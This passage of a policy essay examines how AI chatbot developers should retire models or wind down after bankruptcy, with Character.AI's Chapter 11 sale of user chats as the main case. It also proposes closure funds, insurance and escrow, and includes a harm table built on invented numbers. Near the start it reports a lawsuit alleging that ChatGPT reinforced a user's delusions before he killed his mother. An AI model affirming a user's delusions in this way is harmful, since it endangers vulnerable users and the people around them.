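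The most serious allegation of this kind concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of Adams's estate is suing OpenAI in a California court. The complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, alleges that "ChatGPT eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking" and built a world in which he was surrounded by conspiracies. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over Soelberg's own death (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling allowed the two cases to proceed at the same time but did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault in either.

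Another case shows how quickly a company can act once it has identified a danger. A woman sued OpenAI that month because she feared that her ex-boyfriend, who had just left a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, the day before she sued, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Even if he depended heavily on ChatGPT, that could not justify leaving him with a tool he might use against her.

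If the danger to others comes from a few accounts, the company can close those at once and give everyone else a proper phase-out. It should still offer the people it cuts off a way to reach human help, partly for the safety of those around them. A model that feeds delusions in people the company can't identify is a harder case. Even the user's consent to his own risk is doubtful here, because someone who believes his mother is plotting against him cannot judge whether a chatbot that agrees with him is harming him. If the company has good evidence that this is happening and can't quickly prevent it, it should withdraw the model from everyone without waiting for users to say goodbye.

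### How long a delay can be justified

For harm to users themselves, a developer can compare the harm that continues each week with the harm that a sudden ending does once:

total harm = weekly harm × weeks of delay + harm from the loss after that much notice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people use a model and that continued use causes four serious crises a week among them, such as suicide attempts. Ending access overnight would cause 40 such crises. With one week's notice, the loss would cause 30, with two weeks' 24, with four weeks' 20 and with eight weeks' 18. The first days of notice help most because people need them to find the successor and tell someone what is happening.

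The last two columns add support and safer access. Support, meaning a tested successor and calls from trained people, is assumed to halve the harm from losing the model. Safer access, meaning repairing the model or rerouting dangerous conversations, also halves the weekly harm.

| Delay | Crises from continued use | Crises from the loss | Total | Total with support | Total with support and safer access |
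|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 week | 4 | 30 | 34 | 19 | 17 |
| 2 weeks | 8 | 24 | 32 | 20 | 16 |
| 4 weeks | 16 | 20 | 36 | 26 | 18 |
| 8 weeks | 32 | 18 | 50 | 41 | 25 |

Without support, the break-even delay is just over five weeks, and a longer phase-out does more harm than an overnight stop. The best delay is about two weeks, because after that each extra week adds more crises than it prevents.

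Support shortens the break-even delay to two weeks, because people who have help with the loss gain less from extra time with a harmful model. Support also matters more than timing. An overnight stop with support leads to 20 crises, fewer than even the best delay without support. If the company also makes access safer, both kinds of harm are halved, so the break-even delay returns to about five weeks, but far fewer people are hurt.

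If continued use caused more than ten crises a week, no delay in the table would be worthwhile without support, because even the first week of notice prevents only ten. Keeping the model for the usual three months would be indefensible at that rate, but reasonable if use caused one crisis every two months.

A real developer would know neither number well. Suppose it allows two weeks without support because it believes the model causes four crises a week. If the true figure is twelve, the delay leads to eight more crises than an overnight stop. If it is two, the delay leads to twelve fewer. A short delay can therefore be sensible when the evidence is poor, provided the developer watches for crises from the first day and ends access early if they are more common than expected. The calculation also counts all crises equally, although the people whom the model is harming and the people who would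 be harmed by its loss may be different. An independent reviewer should check which people the company is putting at risk to protect others.

### What strong promises cost

A promise to keep a model available can prevent a developer from acting on such a calculation. With the invented numbers above, a two-year guarantee with no safety exception would allow 416 crises from continued use in order to avoid 40 from a sudden ending. Even a guarantee with an exception could delay small fixes, because a company that has promised to keep one exact version may hesitate to correct a fault that users have come to see as part of the model's personality.

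Organised users can also use a developer's promises to press their demands. The complaints described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) brought the model back within five days, although OpenAI had given no guarantee. If it had, the campaigners would also have had a contract to cite. People whom the model may have harmed, some of whom have died, are unlikely to organise as quickly.

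A safety exception can give companies a reason to misrepresent why they are retiring a model. A company facing lawsuits has a reason to hide a safety problem and blame low usage, while one that finds its guarantee too expensive has a reason to exaggerate a safety problem to escape it. An independent reviewer with access to the test results would make both kinds of dishonesty harder.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that users' attachment to a model makes later safety changes politically and commercially difficult, so developers and regulators can act easily only for a limited time. Naito collected 150 posts, over 90% from X, in the 48 hours after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. About 78% of the 74 Japanese posts expressed attachment to the old model, compared with 38% of the 76 English ones, which contained more protest, jokes and insults. Naito attributes the difference to Japanese culture's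 greater emphasis on relationships and concludes that the time for easy action ends sooner in some countries than in others.

The study is a weak basis for that conclusion. Naito searched for reactions to the loss of GPT-4o, so people who didn't care are largely missing, and the Japanese and English posters may have differed in much besides culture. Naito and a language model each sorted the posts, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.82 between them. But they disagreed about 27 of the 150 posts, so 0.82 is their raw agreement, and kappa, which allows for chance, would be nearer 0.7. That level of agreement is still respectable, and the gap between the languages is too large for sorting errors to explain easily. The more serious problem is that Naito didn't ask anyone whether they would accept a change made for safety. OpenAI had presented the August switch as an upgrade, so the posts can't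 show how people would have responded to evidence of danger.

What OpenAI did next partly supports Naito's argument. Users' attachment helped keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months, even though OpenAI already believed that GPT-5 was safer in an emergency. But their attachment only delayed the retirement.

### Why arbitrary removals also make safety harder

If developers promise nothing and remove models whenever they like, so that users never expect anything else, they also create a safety risk. After OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning in August 2025, Platformer reported that some users suspected the new system of sending their questions to cheaper, less capable models. People who suspect this of an ordinary upgrade will probably suspect it of a safety withdrawal as well. They may ignore the warning and look for the old model, or an imitation of it, from a company with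 weaker safeguards.

Trust also makes it easier to move people quickly. If a company has kept its word about dates, exports and refunds, users have some reason to believe it when it says that a model is dangerous and must be retired in two weeks. Although Naito worries about attachment, Naito proposes gradual rollouts, clear schedules and short periods when both the old and new models are available, rather than abrupt removals. Naito also suggests that developers monitor attachment from the start, through signs such as sustained daily use, so that they can act before a model becomes hard to withdraw.

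A continuity guarantee with a safety exception can still include promises that apply whatever the danger turns out to be. The developer can promise to publish its evidence, keep data exports available and pay for support. With this guarantee, the isolated man might lose GPT-4o after two weeks instead of three months, but he would know why, and someone would call him the evening he lost it.

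## When the developer runs out of money

A continuity guarantee may not hold if the company that gave it goes bankrupt. In the United States, a bankrupt company can drop contracts it can't afford, with the court's permission. The customer then has a claim for damages alongside other unsecured creditors, who often recover only part of what they are owed. A subscriber with a two-year guarantee might lose their companion and receive only a small payment.

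### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. The next day the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, filed a sworn declaration about its finances, which Rijo (2026) summarised in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. The app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it.

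| August 2026 | Total | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $2.8 million | 23 cents |
| Advertising | $2.5 million | 21 cents |
| Operating costs | $13.3–14.3 million | $1.11–1.19 |
| Computing, at 45% of costs | $6.0–6.4 million | 50–54 cents |
| Operating loss | $8–9 million | 67–75 cents |

The operating costs equal the revenue plus the loss. If computing made up 45% of them that month, running the models cost more than the app earned, and the company would have lost money even with no staff. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company also blamed its legal costs, but described the business as unsustainable even without them. Dependent users can make such losses worse, because a subscriber who chats for four hours a day pays the same as one who chats for ten minutes.

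Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It also had $59.4 million in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*), enough to cover about seven months of losses. So it could have paid for an orderly closure, but its users had no right to demand one.

By then Disney had hired most of the staff, and 18 people remained to run the app. Disney had also agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to the company's intellectual property (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). That bid alone would not have kept the app running, because Disney could use the technology without operating the app.

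In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that their subscriptions remained active, that billing was unchanged "for now", and that it intended to warn subscribers before changing paid features. Users could export their data or delete their accounts. The company would wind down the app if nobody made an acceptable offer to continue it. It promised no minimum notice, so someone who renewed in October could not know whether the app would still be running in December.

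This was more candid than the notices from Doubao and Qwen, but many users may never have seen it. The company told the court that its 163 million current and past users were not creditors, and that even emailing them would cost too much. It relied on blog posts and links in the app, according to Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). At ten cents per thousand messages, a typical price for bulk email, emailing all of them would cost about $16,300, and emailing the 12 million active users about $1,200. Formal legal notice costs more, but users needed a plain message advising them to save their chats.

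### Selling the app with its conversations

In mid-November, Character.AI chose a $10 million offer for its app as the opening bid in an auction. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was a day old. The judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, and Character.AI named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026)).

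A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with "therapist" characters. Under the terms then proposed, the buyer would not have had to follow the company's privacy policy or delete data on request, and could have resold the data.

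The draft sale contract omitted all nine conditions on user data that states had requested (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The states and the Justice Department's bankruptcy supervisor also wanted an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026).

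The auction on 1 December raised the price. Smirks and Pangs won the app with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney won its licence for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of the bid for the app, $24.7 million was in cash, as The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...* (2026). The company announced that adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. It also named a backup bidder. The judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and some states still object. The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December.

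If the judge approves the sale, most adult users should keep their companions without interruption, which is far better than what Doubao's users got. But the winning bid equals only about four months of the app's recent losses. The new owner will have to cut costs or raise revenue, perhaps with a cheaper model, more advertising or higher prices. Users could keep a character's name but lose what they liked about it. The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). Users therefore can't assume the old company's promises will bind the new one unless the court's order or the contract includes them.

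### The closure of Soulmate

Soulmate, a much smaller companion app, closed at the end of September 2023, about a week after its users learned it would close. Banks's study of those users, *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), takes its title from the different ways they understood the loss. Their feelings ranged from near indifference to grief. Some talked to their companions about the shutdown, while others tried to recreate them on another service, sometimes describing this as reincarnation.

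Whether users want an export or a last conversation, they need the servers to run for at least a few more days, which is hard to arrange once a company has stopped paying its suppliers.

### Implants whose makers stopped supporting them

People with medical implants have faced a more serious version of this problem. The Argus II, made by the California company Second Sight, gave some blind people limited vision. A camera on glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which passed signals to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received the company's retinal implants.

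Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant, and laid off most of its staff in March 2020. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that working implants kept working, but users could no longer rely on the company for repairs, spare parts or upgrades. When Jeroen Perk's processor broke, he had to find replacement equipment without the company's help. Ross Doerr needed a brain scan to check for a tumour, but his doctors could not get the information they wanted about scanning someone with the implant, so they used a different kind of scan.

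Other patients have had to improvise. Drew's *Abandoned* (2022) describes Markus Möllmann-Bohle, whose implant relieved severe cluster headaches. After its maker collapsed in 2019, Möllmann-Bohle, a trained electrical engineer, kept the equipment working by repairing it himself. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had a brain implant that warned her of seizures. She had to have it removed after its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, although she and her husband had tried to buy it.

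In a consensus statement on neurological implants, Okun and colleagues (2024) define abandonment as a company or research team failing to tell patients beforehand who will be responsible for later support, or failing to provide reasonable support during the device's stated lifetime. The US National Institutes of Health has asked applicants for some brain-device grants to plan for participants' needs after a trial. Others have proposed insurance, money set aside before surgery, and standard parts that another company could repair.

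Like these patients, chatbot users depend on one firm to keep the product working. They are worse off in one respect, because an implant may work for years after its maker fails, while a hosted chatbot stops when the servers do. In most other respects, the patients are much worse off. They have had surgery, removing the device means more surgery, and leaving it in can complicate later medical care. Perk also couldn't switch to another company's implant that evening, whereas the isolated man has other chatbots.

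The comparison therefore supports a duty to plan for failure more strongly than a duty to keep every chatbot running. It also shows why the plan needs money set aside for it and somebody outside the company to carry it out.

### Money set aside for closure

A closure fund pays for the last few months of service, exports and support. Somebody outside the company has to hold it in trust for users, because creditors can claim the company's ordinary cash. Similarly, before American coal companies start mining, they must post a bond to cover restoring the land.

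Running Character.AI's full service for three months without any income would have cost about $40–43 million. The company could have run a smaller service for the same period for about $6 million by closing the app to new users and cutting computing to a quarter, enough for about half an hour a day per user. This estimate assumes that the remaining 18 employees cost $20,000 each a month. Character.AI could have saved $6 million in just under two years by setting aside 5% of revenue at the August level.

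The company pays into the fund, and presumably passes some of the cost on to subscribers and advertisers. A small start-up might struggle to pay, so the requirement could begin once an app has, say, 100,000 regular users. A fund doesn't require the company to give anyone's conversations to another firm. If the model is unsafe, the trustee should spend the money on exports and human support rather than on running the model for three more months.

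### Insurance

Insurance could provide the same $6 million from the first day, while a fund takes time to build. If the company had a 10% chance of failing each year, the premium would be at least $600,000 a year, or about 1% of Character.AI's annual revenue at the August rate. The insurer's costs and profit would add to that.

An insurer would lose heavily if a fall in AI investment closed many companies at once. A shared fund, backed by a larger insurer or a government, could better absorb those losses. British package-holiday companies pay £2.50 per traveller into such a fund, which helped bring customers home when Thomas Cook collapsed in 2019.

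Insurers don't need to read conversations to sell this cover, but they would want to know about lawsuits and safety failures. They might refuse to insure the riskiest apps, which would be a useful warning to regulators but would leave those apps' users unprotected. A policy should cover the cost of a safe closure even if it doesn't include the cost of keeping the model running.

### Depositing weights and code with a third party

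In an escrow arrangement, a company deposits something with an independent holder, who releases it if stated conditions are met. Businesses already use escrow for software they depend on. A chatbot developer could deposit the model's weights, system instructions, memory software and safety filters, with directions for running them. The holder should test the deposit on its own machines, because otherwise a missing component might go unnoticed until the developer's engineers have left.

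Tests and updates cost money, and running the model after its release from escrow costs much more. Escrow without a closure fund may preserve a model that nobody can afford to host. A new host may also depend on the old company's suppliers. Character.AI asked the court for permission to pay up to $2.5 million to suppliers, including those that stored its data and ran its platform, because it could have lost the data without them.

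A bankrupt developer may also have no legal right to pass on parts of its model. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that a bankrupt company's AI may combine its own code with licensed data or another company's weights. Another firm, Baker Donelson, explains that under section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, a licensee of intellectual property can keep its rights after a bankrupt owner rejects the agreement, provided it keeps paying royalties. A developer could therefore license the model in advance to a non-profit organisation that would run it if the developer failed. It is less clear whether the section covers every part of an AI model, so the contract should list the parts separately.

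The deposit should not include users' conversations. Users can export their chats and give them to the new host. The release conditions should exclude any model that its developer or a regulator has withdrawn for safety reasons. For other models, an independent reviewer should check that the new host can operate the safety filters before the holder releases anything.

### An obligation to publish the code

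Publishing the code would let anyone keep a product going. When the American company Embodied failed in late 2024, Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, was expected to stop working once the company's servers shut down. Embodied released software that let owners run their own replacement server. This helped technically skilled families most, and the robot still needed an outside language model to hold a conversation.

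A legal obligation to publish everything would cost creditors money. Bidders offered over $50 million in total for Character.AI's app and technology, and would presumably have offered less for something their competitors could download free. Some of the lost money might otherwise have gone to people with harm claims against the company. Companies would also pay more to borrow, since lenders could recover less after a failure.

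The safety problem is harder to solve, since nobody can withdraw published weights. Publishing the technical details of the Argus II implant would mainly help patients and the people repairing their devices, whereas someone could use a published model to harm others. A sensible obligation would require developers to publish the software that connects users' devices and the format of users' exported data, but not the weights. Developers must never publish users' conversations.

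### Transfer to another operator

A sale costs users the least at the time, since the buyer pays and the creditors receive the money. It can also keep the characters, the notes and the app together, which none of the other remedies does reliably. But the developer has to find a buyer, and the buyer may want the data more than the service.

Character.AI's sale depended on a court order allowing chats to move without users' further consent (Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026)). For people who still use the app, the company can reasonably argue that a companion is of little use without its history, and that users who missed a request for consent would be upset to find that history gone. But only about 12 million of its 163 million current and past users, or 7%, were active in a typical month. The other 151 million gain nothing from the sale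 of their chats unless they come back.

The court could at first keep all the conversation histories under a trustee's control. When users next opened the app, they would choose whether to give the new owner their history. If they agreed, the conversation would continue where it stopped. The trustee would keep the other histories for a year so that users could return for a copy, then delete whatever courts didn't need as evidence. A buyer who only wants to run the app would lose little. There is a precedent for binding the buyer. After the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its buyer agreed to honour the existing privacy policy and customers' right to delete their data.

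A transfer can also keep a dangerous product in use. Families have sued Character.AI over suicides and self-harm, and the attorneys general complained that bidders, but not the court, had received information about its safety failures. The judge should see that information before approving a buyer. The buyer should have to keep the existing safeguards, employ enough people to run them, and report serious incidents to a regulator. If no buyer will accept those terms, the app should close, and the money from the other assets should first pay for exports and for people distressed users can call. Creditors will object to losing that money, so it is better to set it aside while the company is still solvent.
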